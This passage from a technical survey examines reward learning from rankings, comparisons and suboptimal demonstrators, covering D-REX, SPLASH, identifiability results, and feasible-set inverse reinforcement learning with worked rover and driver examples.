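The table also shows that correlation can be a misleading measure of accuracy. With fewer demonstrations, S3RR's reward had a correlation of 0.936 on HalfCheetah, almost the same as SSRR's, but its policy's return was only a fifth as high. On Ant, a reward with a correlation of 0.941 led to a much worse policy than D-REX's reward, which had a correlation of 0.621. The three Ant returns are almost identical and just under the 1,000 points that the standard task gives for staying upright for 1,000 steps. The policies may therefore have learned to stand nearly still, though Chen and colleagues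 did not determine the cause.

### Games in which players can lose ground

D-REX inherits T-REX's rule that the snippet from the better trajectory must not start earlier than the snippet from the worse one. This rule suits a race but not a contest in which a team can fall behind. Suppose one noisy team loses by three points and an even noisier one loses by five. D-REX may label the end of the first game, when the team is three points down, as better than the start of the second, when the score is still tied.

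Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, adapted D-REX to long adversarial games of this kind. They tested it on capture-the-flag with two small boats per team, and made four changes:

- **Choices.** Human demonstrators chose manoeuvres such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat" instead of steering the boats, and the noise replaced manoeuvres too.
- **Comparisons.** SPLASH compares whole games, sampled at every fortieth time step, instead of snippets.
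- **Score.** It discards any pair in which the supposedly better game had a lower score or a worse result. An extra term in the loss makes the final state of a won game worth more than a starting state, and the final state of a lost game worth less.
- **Smoothing.** The loss penalises sudden changes in reward from one sampled state to the next.

The first change improved the clone. Of two clones trained on the same 50 games, the one that chose manoeuvres beat the simulator's standard opponent 99 times out of 100, while the one that chose steering actions won twice.

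To test SPLASH's reward, Crowley and colleagues compared it with D-REX's, giving both methods the same clone, noise levels and number of training pairs. They trained both on games with at least 50% noise and checked the predictions on better games. In their plots, SPLASH's predicted returns follow the true score much more closely than D-REX's. SPLASH's reward also rises when the team captures a flag and falls when the opponents do, while D-REX's fluctuates without a clear pattern. Crowley and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, so the numerical comparison with SSRR and S3RR cannot include SPLASH.

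The comparison also favours SPLASH because it chooses its training pairs using the same score that the plots report, which D-REX could not access. A score is a kind of judge, and if a task provides one for every game, those scores could also be used to rank the games accurately for T-REX.

Crowley and colleagues did not train a policy on SPLASH's reward, so there is no return to compare with D-REX's. They tested real boats on the Charles River in Boston, where the team won one game, lost one and drew one. But those boats ran the cloned policy, which is produced before SPLASH learns any reward, so the games are not evidence that the reward is accurate.

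## How much a comparison tells compared with a demonstration

The Atari scores of T-REX and GAIL do not show whether comparisons or demonstrations contain more information about the reward. This is easier to judge geometrically, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each comparison or demonstration then rules out some of the possible weights, and the size of the remaining region measures how ambiguous the reward still is.

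### Half-planes and wedges

The rover's three trajectories had these counts of sunny and muddy cells: A (3, 2), B (1, 0) and C (1, 1). Each possible reward is a point on a plane, with the weight on sun along the horizontal axis and the weight on mud along the vertical one. The true reward is at (2, −1). Multiplying both weights by the same positive number never changes which trajectory is better, so only the direction from the origin matters, and a disc of radius 1 around the origin is enough to represent all the possibilities.

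If a judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂, the weights must satisfy

$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(\tau_1)-\Phi(\tau_2)\big)\ge 0,$$

where Φ(τ) lists the feature totals of a trajectory. The boundary of this condition is a straight line through the centre, and the comparison removes everything on one side of it. With more than two features, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and each comparison removes a half-space.

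Preferring B to C removes the upper half of the disc, where mud has a positive weight. Preferring A to B removes the half where the two weights sum to less than zero. Together they leave a 45-degree wedge, an eighth of the disc. Preferring A to C removes nothing more, because the other two comparisons already imply it.

An expert who demonstrates A provides two comparisons, A over B and A over C. The boundaries of these comparisons are only 18 degrees apart, so they rule out nearly the same half of the possible rewards.

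| Feedback | Share of the disc left |
|---|---|
| B over C | 50% |
| Demonstration of A | 45% |
| A over B over C | 12.5% |

Demonstrations give more information when the expert has more alternatives. On a route of six moves with four possible directions, the expert rejects three alternatives at every move, so one demonstration gives up to 18 half-planes. However, the learner needs a model of where each rejected move would have led to use these half-planes, and it doesn't need such a model to use comparisons.

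Learning from a demonstration also requires a good demonstrator. If the rover's driver could manage only route B, and the learner assumed B was the best route, the learner would infer that B is better than A and rule out the true weights. A ranking of B over C would still be correct despite the driver's limited skill.

### Unlimited feedback of each kind

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of policies leaves a region of possible reward weights no larger than the one left by knowing only the optimal policy (Proposition 2). Knowing the optimal policy tells us that it beats every other policy. A complete ranking includes those comparisons and also compares the other policies with each other. Each added comparison restricts the weights to a half-space, so it can't enlarge the region.

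The two regions may be the same size. Suppose a yard has no mud and its three routes pass through three, two and one sunny cells. A demonstration of the first route shows that sun is good, which also determines the ranking of the other two routes.

Larian and colleagues make the stronger claim that, for trajectories, unlimited comparisons always leave a strictly smaller region than unlimited demonstrations. They start from the same inclusion, then take two suboptimal trajectories and argue that some reward agrees with every demonstration but puts these two in the wrong order. In the rover's yard, the weights (1, 1) give such a reward, because they make A the best route but wrongly put C above B.

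The proof derives the existence of such a reward from the fact that no demonstration compares the two trajectories directly. The yard without mud is a counterexample to this step. An appendix repairs the proof by adding the assumption that the demonstrations leave the order of at least one pair of trajectories undetermined, but this assumption is most of what the strict result claims.

Comparisons can also fail to reveal what a demonstration does when outcomes depend on chance. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. Gambling is better if the prize is above 10. An error-free judge who compares outcomes prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9. A single expert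 demonstration therefore shows whether to gamble, which no number of these comparisons can reveal.

Larian and colleagues ran their experiments in deterministic environments, where this problem doesn't arise. It doesn't affect Proposition 2 either, because a ranking of policies compares their average returns, which account for the probability of each outcome.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by working out which changes to the reward each kind of data cannot detect. Optimal behaviour leaves more ambiguity than almost any other source they study, but that ambiguity is tolerable if the goal is only an optimal policy for the same environment. The same is true of the other sources, with the notable exception of error-free comparisons, which may not be enough to find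 an optimal policy when the environment is partly random.

### Five queries of each kind

With little data, however, demonstrations narrow down the reward more than comparisons do. Larian and colleagues drew random sets of five demonstrations or five comparisons in a small grid world with two features. The demonstrations left a smaller region of reward functions consistent with the data.

Larian and colleagues then varied the budget from 1 to 20 queries, with 100 random sets at each budget, and measured what share of the disc remained. One demonstration usually left only a thin sliver. One comparison left a wide wedge, and comparisons came close to demonstrations only from about 15 queries. The paper says that comparisons "overtake" demonstrations as the budget grows, but in its measurements demonstrations are ahead at every budget, and comparisons overtake them only in the theoretical limit.

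The two other kinds of feedback tested, correcting a trajectory and stopping it partway, removed ambiguity more slowly and soon levelled off, because repeated queries constrained the reward in similar ways.

Comparing the two methods by number of queries favours demonstrations, because a choice between two recordings provides at most one bit of information, while a route of six moves, each in one of four directions, can provide up to 12. But judging a pair of recordings may be far easier than producing a good recording. The experiment also assumed that every demonstration was optimal, so it does not show how quickly the advantage of demonstrations disappears with weaker demonstrators.

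### How far seven comparisons go

Brown and colleagues estimate how quickly comparisons reduce the ambiguity. If each random half-space removes half of the remaining false rewards, removing x% of them takes

$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

comparisons (Corollary 1). For 99%, this gives log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6, or seven comparisons.

The derivation assumes that a random comparison is equally likely to eliminate any false reward. But a reward that points away from the true one fails most comparisons, while one that points in almost the same direction fails only when the two trajectories have nearly equal returns. The false rewards that survive the first few comparisons are therefore the hardest to eliminate.

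With two features, the average size of the remaining wedge has an exact formula. Each comparison cuts the disc along a line through the centre at a random angle. After k comparisons, the nearest line on each side of the true direction is on average 180/(k + 1) degrees away. The wedge between these two lines therefore averages 360/(k + 1) degrees, or 1/(k + 1) of the disc.

| Random comparisons | Left according to Corollary 1 | Average left with two features |
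|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 4.8% |

With two features, the corollary's rate matches that of a judge who answers carefully chosen questions. If every question splits the remaining wedge in half, seven answers leave less than 1%. With random comparisons, getting down to 1% takes 99. The corollary is more accurate with many features, at least for the first few comparisons, because most false rewards are then at nearly a right angle to the true one, and a random comparison eliminates about half of them.

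Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample random half-spaces in practice. A comparison's boundary depends on the difference between two trajectories, so the available trajectories limit the possible boundaries. Real comparisons are also redundant. In T-REX's ranking of twelve games, the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply all the others.

The differences may also point in the same direction. In the earlier D-REX example, the clumsy driver's average count of sunny cells fell twice as fast as its average count of muddy cells with each increase in noise. Every comparison between those averages therefore cuts the disc along the same line, and half the disc remains however many noise levels D-REX adds.

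Larian and colleagues saw a similar effect in LavaMiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with lava to avoid. Randomly paired trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched, and many comparisons therefore provided no information about the most important feature. Emergency stops worked better there because they tended to come just before the robot entered the lava.

### What one environment cannot reveal

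Suppose every route across the rover's yard passes through one muddy gate and touches no other mud. Every trajectory then contains exactly one muddy cell, so the mud's contribution to the reward cancels out of every comparison. Neither rankings nor demonstrations from that yard could show whether the weight on mud is −1 or +5. The difference would matter in a yard that also had a dry route, where a rover with a weight of +5 would seek out the mud.

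Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. They suppose that a second environment adds a new direction to those in which the feature totals of trajectories can differ in the first. They then change the true weights by adding a multiple of the part of the new direction that is perpendicular to all the old ones. This changes no comparison in the first environment, but a large enough multiple reverses a comparison in the second.

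The same condition limits what small data sets can determine. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that identifying a linear reward from Bradley–Terry comparisons requires feature differences in as many independent directions as there are features. In an area with 130 weights, RankIRL's thirty taxi drivers provide at most 29 such directions, so at least 101 remain undetermined.

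Larian and colleagues also sampled 200 grid worlds of six cells each, with two features. The optimal demonstrations narrowed the reward to a thin wedge in some layouts and left a much larger region in others. They calculated each region from all the optimal demonstrations, without comparisons between worse routes, so this is evidence about demonstrations only. With two features, their theorem applies only to layouts where all the feature differences lie along one line.

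A learned reward may also fail if the same moves start to have different results. Suppose the rover's wheels slip, so that a move north ends in a sunny cell half the time and a muddy one otherwise, with an average reward of 0.5. Demonstrations reveal at most that average, so rewards of 2 and −1 fit them as well as rewards of 0.5 for both cells. If someone fixes the wheels so that the move always ends in the same cell, the two sets of rewards give the move different values.

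Skalse and colleagues prove that, after such a change, even unlimited demonstrations can leave the reward for the affected moves essentially unconstrained. Comparisons can constrain it more, because a judge can see whether a particular run ended in sun or mud. The theorem applies when the reward may depend freely on where each move ends. If every sunny cell must have the same weight, other moves can help determine that weight.

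Demonstrations from more environments reduce the ambiguity about the reward. Amin and Singh proved that only a logarithmic number of demonstrations can resolve it if they come from a suitable family of environments with different transitions. Brown and colleagues suggest that D-REX's noise is an efficient way to imitate such changes in transitions.

To test teaching across environments, Larian and colleagues designed Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), which lists all the half-spaces that feedback could produce in the training environments. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new half-spaces, and selects feedback within the chosen environments in the same way.

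The experiments used 50 grid worlds and 50 LavaMiniGrid layouts, with ten of each kept for testing. The LavaMiniGrid reward penalised distance to the goal (−1), touching lava (−8), being next to lava (−2) and each step (−0.05). Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin method then learned a reward from the selected feedback. The measure of accuracy was regret, the true return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true reward.

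Over ten seeds, the rewards HSCOT learned had zero regret in the unseen grid worlds and nearly zero in the unseen lava layouts, whether it used demonstrations or comparisons. Choosing feedback at random with the same budget left regret with both types of feedback. HSCOT needed fewer environments with demonstrations than with comparisons, on average 4.3 versus 6.3 in the grid worlds and 5.5 versus 7.5 in the lava layouts.

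In these experiments, choosing good questions mattered more than choosing between demonstrations and comparisons. But HSCOT's teacher knows the true reward and never makes a mistake, and a person who knew the reward weights could write them down instead of teaching them. Ranking whatever recordings are available is closer to the random baseline, where demonstrations remained comparatively effective.

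### Scale, magnitude and the constant per step

An error-free ranking gives no information about the scale of the reward and may give little about relative magnitudes, as the gamble with a prize of 9 or 11 showed. Longer trajectories could help there. If each contained two plays, one win and one loss would total −1 or 1, depending on the prize, and a judge could compare that total with the 0 from playing safe twice.

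A judge who makes mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model reveals more than a perfect one. Suppose repeated questions show that the judge prefers B to C 73% of the time and A to B 88% of the time. The model converts these frequencies into return differences of 1 and 2:

$$-w_{\text{mud}}=1,\qquad 2w_{\text{sun}}+2w_{\text{mud}}=2.$$

If the judge's rationality parameter β is 1, each answer now gives a line instead of half the disc, and the two lines cross at the true weights, (2, −1). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states the general result that, if the judge sees everything that happens, exact choice probabilities determine the return of every trajectory up to a shared constant, and therefore the optimal policy. These probabilities do not necessarily determine the reward at each step.

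Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on unlimited repetition and on the exact form of the errors. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of getting any comparison wrong, however close the pair. The model then converts every preference into a difference of about 2.2. A would be 2.2 above B and B 2.2 above C, which puts A 4.4 above C, but the direct comparison of A and C would give a difference of only 2.2.

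Large differences are hard to measure even when the model is right, because a difference of 10 produces only one wrong answer in about 22,000. T-REX used a single ranking by true score, which contained no inconsistent answers and so gave no information of this kind about the size of differences.

Knox and colleagues show that adding a constant to the reward at each step can reverse which behavior is best, even though comparisons of equally long trajectories cannot detect the change. Suppose a rover loses 1 point per step until it reaches its charging pad. Adding 2 to every step turns the loss into a gain of 1, so the best policy is now to avoid the pad forever. Comparing three-step clips cannot reveal the difference. A judge's preference between a complete three-step route and a complete ten-step route does reveal it, because the returns are −3 and −10 under the true reward but 3 and 10 under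 the altered one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the reward of every possible move, which seems to conflict with the ambiguity in T-REX's rewards. The difference is that their proof allows fragments of any length, including a comparison between one move and no move at all, which fixes the zero point. T-REX used snippets of equal length in most Atari games, so its labels could not determine a constant added to every step's reward. The sigmoid then made every step's reward positive.

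Knox and colleagues propose a different model, in which judges prefer trajectories with less regret, meaning those whose actions are closer to optimal. They prove that an unlimited number of such preferences identifies a reward with the correct optimal policies, even if the judge makes no errors. But the judge must recognise optimal actions, a requirement that Knox and colleagues compare to the usual assumption that demonstrators act well.

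### From ambiguity to lost return

The size of the remaining region does not show how much the ambiguity could reduce return. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the region and treat it as the true one. They instead choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all rewards in the region, and use that loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is for the task.

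The rover's second yard has two routes. One passes through three sunny and three muddy cells, and the other through two sunny cells and no mud. For weights of length 1, the table gives the most the rover could lose by committing to each route instead of the other.

| Feedback from the first yard | Worst loss on the muddy route | Worst loss on the dry route |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of A | 1.41 | 3.16 |
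| A over B over C | 1.41 | 1.00 |

With only the demonstration, the cautious choice is the muddy route, because mud might still be valuable. The ranking rules out rewards that value mud and makes the dry route the cautious choice, which is correct under the true weights. The ranking shrinks the region of possible weights by 72%, but the guaranteed limit on the loss falls by only 29%, from 1.41 to 1.00, because the ranking still allows rewards under which mud hardly matters. Under those rewards, the dry route gives up a sunny cell for little benefit.

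## Demonstrators with known levels of suboptimality

A learner can also use demonstrators of mixed skill without ranking them, given a limit on how far each may fall short of optimal. It keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. For example, a fleet manager may be unable to rank the drivers by skill but still know that each earns at least 80% of what the best possible driver would.

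### One optimal expert and several weaker ones

Poiani and colleagues assume that the learner observes an optimal expert and weaker ones. For each weaker expert i, the learner is also given a limit ξᵢ on how far that expert's return can fall below the optimal expert's from any starting state.

Their simplest example has one decision. The optimal expert takes action 1, the weaker expert takes action 2, and each action's reward lies between 0 and 1. The optimal expert's choice shows that r₁ ≥ r₂, and the limit on the weaker expert's suboptimality adds r₁ − r₂ ≤ ξ. At ξ = 0.5, the value they plot, the limit removes a quarter of the rewards consistent with the optimal expert's choice. At ξ = 0.1, it would remove 81%.

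The limit rules out rewards that make the weaker expert's choice look too bad, while a ranking rules out rewards that make it look too good. This difference matters at the fork where the optimal rover drives to the charging pad and never shows whether gravel is better than the ditch. A limit on how bad the gravel is doesn't show that the ditch is worse. The theory also covers experts who are suboptimal by at least a known amount. Knowing that minimum for a driver who ends up in the ditch would settle the question and, unlike a ranking, would also show roughly how bad the ditch is.

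In larger tasks, every feasible reward consists of a shaping term and a penalty ζ(s, a) for each action that the optimal expert never takes. Poiani and colleagues prove that the weaker experts restrict only the penalties. The discounted penalties that expert i collects from any starting state must total at most ξᵢ. Weaker experts therefore add information only where they act differently from the optimal one, and the ambiguity from shaping remains.

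With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty could be as large as 10. A weaker expert with ξ = 1 who always takes the penalised action reduces that maximum to 1. If the expert takes the action only one time in ten and rarely returns to that state, the maximum stays near 10.

Poiani and colleagues suggest ways to calculate ξ without knowing the reward, but the results can be too loose to help. If an expert pursues the right reward with a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, for example, the limit is

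$$\xi=\frac{2|\gamma-\gamma'|}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}.$$

For factors of 0.9 and 0.89 this gives 1.8, which is useful. For 0.9 and 0.8 it gives 10, which rules nothing out.

Another of their formulas sets too small a limit on the expert's loss, which can exclude the true reward. If the expert's action probabilities differ from the optimal ones by at most ε in total, the formula limits the loss to ε/(1 − γ). Suppose a rover earns 1 per step while it stays on the road, and a careless driver has a 5% chance at each step of getting stuck for good, with no further reward. Then ε is 0.1, and for γ = 0.9 the formula gives a limit of 1, but the driver loses about 3.4.

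An earlier version of the work, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, gives more detail on how much data the method needs. The learner can query a simulator at any state and action, and each query returns the next state and one action from every expert. To estimate the feasible set to within η with probability 1 − δ, any method needs at least on the order of

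$$\frac{SA}{\eta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta}+S\right)$$

queries, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Learning from the optimal expert alone already costs this much, so weaker experts shrink the set without making it cheaper to estimate.

Weaker experts can also increase the number of samples needed. When the limits on their suboptimality are small, a second lower bound applies, which grows as their rarest actions become rarer. Poiani and colleagues conclude that the problem is statistically harder than learning from one expert, though the increase seems minor in most cases. In a yard of 100 cells with four moves, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the second bound exceeds the first only if an expert's rarest action has a probability below about 1 in 14,000, ignoring constants. Sampling every state and action equally often is close to the best possible strategy when the limits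 are no larger than the probability of that rarest action.

### Several experts who are all optimal

Differences in environment can remove the ambiguity that differences in skill leave. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) study experts who share one reward but face different transition probabilities or use different discount factors. Each expert maximises return plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping their actions random. Their action frequencies are therefore informative, like those of a Boltzmann-rational learner. If π is one expert's policy and T gives the transition probabilities, the reward must have the form

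$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

Any choice of v(s) gives a reward that explains this expert's behavior, so one unknown per state remains. A second expert with a different T or γ provides another equation for the same reward. The two equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when a matrix built from both sets of transitions and discounts has rank 2S − 1.

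This condition held in all 100 random tasks that Rolland and colleagues generated, and in a grid of 100 cells where one expert's moves went astray more often than the other's. It always fails if actions don't affect part of the state, such as wind or market prices. In a windy grid with 400 states, data from four experts who faced different winds did not identify the reward but were enough to train an optimal policy for a new wind pattern. In an investment model with 400 states, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799, but restricting the reward to three known features identified it exactly.

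All of these experts are optimal, so the results don't apply to a fleet of good and bad drivers in one city. Poiani and colleagues' method applies to such a fleet, as long as one driver is optimal.

### No optimal expert

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, does not require any demonstrator to be optimal. It represents demonstrator k by an occupancy d_k, the discounted share of time spent on each state-action pair, with the shares adding up to 1. The rewards r cannot be negative and must also add up to 1 over all pairs, which fixes their scale. Demonstrator k's return is r·d_k, and r is feasible if, for every k, the best possible return under r exceeds r·d_k by at most ε_k.

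Finding the best possible return would normally mean solving the MDP for each candidate reward. Linear programming avoids this. A reward is feasible if there is a number v(s) for each state such that

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0\cdot v-r\cdot d_k\le\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every }k,$$

$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for every }s,a.$$

Here μ₀ is the distribution of starting states and P gives the transition probabilities. The first condition keeps each demonstrator's suboptimality within its limit, and the second makes v(s) at least as large as the best return available from s. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so a standard solver can search the whole set.

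Suppose the rover chooses once between a sunny, a muddy and a rocky track, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Two drivers each take the sunny track half the time. Otherwise, Driver 1 takes the muddy track and Driver 2 takes the rocky one. Both fall short of the optimal expected reward by ½, and the learner knows this limit on their suboptimality.

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the gap, which is the largest shortfall of the truly optimal policy under any feasible reward. With driver 1 alone, the reward (0, 1, 0) is feasible because driver 1 would fall short by ½, which is the limit. The truly optimal policy takes the sunny track and would earn nothing under that reward, so the gap is 1, the largest possible. Adding driver 2 excludes this reward, because driver 2 would also earn nothing and fall short by twice the limit. The worst reward left is (0, ⅔, ⅓), and the gap falls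 to ⅔. Neither driver is near optimal or better than the other, but they make different mistakes. With ten bad tracks and ten such drivers, each failing on a different track, the gap would be 0.53.

### When more demonstrators help

Like an extra comparison, an extra demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. The set shrinks exactly when some reward still in it would put the new demonstrator further below optimal than their limit allows. Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. The set shrinks if

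$$\varepsilon'<\frac{\alpha}{|Z|},$$

where ε′ is the new limit, α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends on pairs that nobody has visited before, and |Z| is the number of pairs already visited. For driver 2, α is ½ and |Z| is 2, so the limit would have to be below ¼. It is ½, and the set shrinks anyway, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It also becomes very strict in large tasks, where earlier demonstrators have visited hundreds of pairs.

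The first recovery theorem covers demonstrators who together come close to the optimal policy's occupancy d\*:

$$\text{gap}\le\min_{\text{mixtures}}\big(\|d-d^*\|_1+\varepsilon\big).$$

A mixture averages the demonstrators' occupancies and limits, using any chosen weights. Under a feasible reward, the mixture's return is within ε of the best possible. No reward exceeds 1, so the optimal policy's return differs from the mixture's by at most the total difference in occupancy. The two rover drivers are too far from optimal for this to help, because every mixture of them gives a bound of 1.5 and the gap can never exceed 1.

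The second theorem is meant for this situation. For any reward r̃ under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ, it requires a reward r′ that makes the optimal policy optimal, and a demonstrator whose shortfall under r′ is within δ of their limit. This demonstrator must also be further behind the optimal policy under r̃ than under r′. Their total shortfall under r̃ then exceeds the limit, which excludes r̃. If such an r′ and demonstrator exist for every such r̃, the gap is at most δ.

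The condition is much harder to meet than Kim and colleagues suggest in describing it as requiring only sufficient coverage. If a reward is positive for an action the optimal policy never takes and 0 for everything else, the optimal policy gets 0, and no demonstrator can do worse. The theorem therefore works only if δ is at least as large as the optimal policy's shortfall under every reward of this kind. On the three tracks that shortfall is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although driver 2 did reduce the gap.

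Coverage also cannot reduce the gap below a certain level. A constant reward, like the all-zero reward, fits any behaviour, so it satisfies every limit. If a reward is 90% constant and 10% some badly wrong reward, every shortfall is a tenth of what it would be under the wrong reward alone, so none is above 0.1. If all the limits are 0.1 or more, this mixture is feasible whatever the demonstrators did. A small gap therefore requires at least one demonstrator with a small limit.

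### One good driver among many bad ones

Kim and colleagues also compare their method with maximum entropy IRL and with T-REX's pairwise loss. For each, they construct data on which the estimator's error stays large while the first theorem's bound is as close to zero as desired.

In the maximum entropy example, drivers choose between a sunny and a muddy track. One good driver takes the sunny track 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01. Several bad drivers always take the muddy track and have a limit of 1. The theorem bounds the gap at 0.03. The maximum entropy estimator gives each driver a rationality β, fixed beforehand from their limit, and then finds the reward that makes everyone's choices most probable. If β is 1 for everyone, three bad drivers are enough to make the estimator put all the reward on the muddy track. If β is 0.1 for the bad drivers, 16 are needed.

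This result depends on the bad drivers having a β above zero. No driver can fall short by more than 1, so a limit of 1 excludes nothing, and the bad drivers' demonstrations don't affect the result of the set-based method. If their β were 0, they wouldn't affect the result of the maximum entropy method either, and it would put the whole reward on the sunny track.

Some methods estimate β from the data instead of fixing it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) fit a shared reward together with each demonstrator's β and personal bias, giving more weight to more precise demonstrators. This probably wouldn't help here, because drivers who always take the muddy track look extremely precise, and their recordings don't show that they are consistently wrong. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that other rewards can fit as well as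 the true one under their model. The declared limits resolve this ambiguity by showing which driver to trust.

The ranking example uses the same three tracks and four drivers. The first driver always takes the sunny track and has a suboptimality limit of 0. Two others take the sunny track 5% of the time and the muddy track otherwise. The last always takes the rocky track. The estimator receives three comparisons, which rank each of the first three drivers above the last. Because rewards must add up to 1, any reward assigned to sun is unavailable to mud. Two comparisons favour mud and one favours sun, so the estimator assigns all the reward to mud, (0, 1, 0), and the truly optimal policy earns nothing under this estimate.

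The data omit the most important comparison, between the optimal driver and one of the muddy ones. Adding it once changes the estimate to about (0.94, 0.06, 0), which makes the sunny track best. The result also depends on requiring rewards to add up to 1, which T-REX doesn't do. If each reward could be anything from 0 to 1, the original three comparisons would tie sun and mud at 1 each. The set-based method succeeds in this example because a limit of 0 identifies the first driver as optimal. The example therefore doesn't show that a complete ranking would mislead the learner.

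Both constructions show a real difference between the methods. A likelihood adds up the evidence across demonstrators, so many poor ones can outweigh a good one, whereas each limit must hold regardless of the others.

### Choosing one reward from the set

The learner eventually has to choose a single reward from the feasible set. The set always includes the constant reward, even when the gap is small, because the truly optimal policy has no shortfall under a constant reward. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good policy. With the good driver's limit of 0.01, rewards of 0.495 for sun and 0.505 for mud are feasible because the truly optimal policy falls short by only 0.01 under them, but a rover trained on them would always take the muddy track.

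Kim and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **Unvisited pairs.** Require every action that no demonstrator took to be worse than the best action by some margin. This discourages rewards for untried behaviour, including behaviour better than any in the data.
- **Performance gaps.** Add comparisons with a minimum difference. If A beats B by at least 0.1 and B beats C by at least 0.2, every remaining reward must separate the best and worst policies by at least 0.3. A plain ranking that allows ties has a minimum difference of 0, so it would let the constant reward back in.
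- **A bad baseline.** Choose the feasible reward that gives the average demonstrator the largest lead over a policy known to be much worse.

The experiments use the last of these rules, which in effect ranks the demonstrators above the baseline, much as D-REX ranks a clone above random play. If the baseline in the example with drivers 1 and 2 picks a track at random, this rule selects (1, 0, 0), the true reward. It would select the same reward without any limits, so the comparison with the baseline alone determines the selection in that example.

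### Portals and arithmetic tools

The first experiment used a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that a traveller could enter to reach another cell. In one setting, the k-th demonstrator knew how to use the first k portals, so later demonstrators were better. In the other, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, and no two knew the same one. Kim and colleagues drew 100 trajectories from each demonstrator and repeated the test on 20 random maps. The table shows the average shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, so lower is better.

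| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Increasingly skilled | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The two settings are identical with a single demonstrator, so the differences between those rows roughly show the chance variation. The improvement with 20 demonstrators is far larger than these differences. The maximum entropy method hardly improved when each demonstrator knew one portal, because it fitted the average behaviour of demonstrators who took the wrong action at 19 out of 20 portals.

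The second theorem can't predict the fall to 0.043, although Kim and colleagues write that it does. In this grid, a policy could head for a central cell and stay there by repeating an action that the optimal policy never takes. It would spend about 0.61 of its discounted time on that action, so δ would have to be at least 0.61. The limits alone don't explain the result either. They were all 0.1, so the blending argument shows that the set still contained rewards with a shortfall of about 0.06, more than either final figure. The rule for choosing a reward must have contributed, and the maximum entropy method had no baseline policy to compare with.

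All demonstrators had the same limit, even the one who knew every portal, so the experiment doesn't test whether knowing their different levels helps. The measure is also easy to satisfy, since a constant reward would score a perfect 0. The true return of a policy trained on the learned reward would have been a better test. Kim and colleagues say they left out the ranking method because it performed worse than the other two and needs a strict order. They give no figures for its performance, and the demonstrators in the first setting did have a strict order.

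The second experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of the five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The experiment measured how often the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. With the set-based method, the model did so in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five, averaging 70.2%. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

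Here, too, the set-based method was given extra information, in the form of a baseline solution with "unknown" in place of every tool. This baseline therefore differed from each demonstrator's solution only where the demonstrator was right. The maximum entropy method was given only the demonstrators' solutions, in which "unknown" was often the most common entry. T-REX could have used the same information by ranking each demonstrator's solution above the baseline, but Kim and colleagues report no such test.

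### What the person has to supply

Setting a limit on a demonstrator's suboptimality requires a rough estimate of the best possible performance, on the same scale as the reward. For taxi drivers, this is how much a perfect driver would earn, and estimating that is harder than judging which of two drivers earns more. A generous limit won't rule out the true reward function, but it will rule out few others.

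Guessing the limits too low can do more damage. If the limits for drivers 1 and 2 were 0.3 instead of ½, the true reward (1, 0, 0) would no longer be feasible, and the reward for sun could exceed those for mud and rock by at most 0.6. With limits of 0, only the constant reward would remain. More data cannot restore a reward that a limit has excluded, whereas a wrong comparison in T-REX's loss only shifts the estimate, which other comparisons can correct. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. This requires another way to judge performance, which could be used to rank the demonstrators instead.

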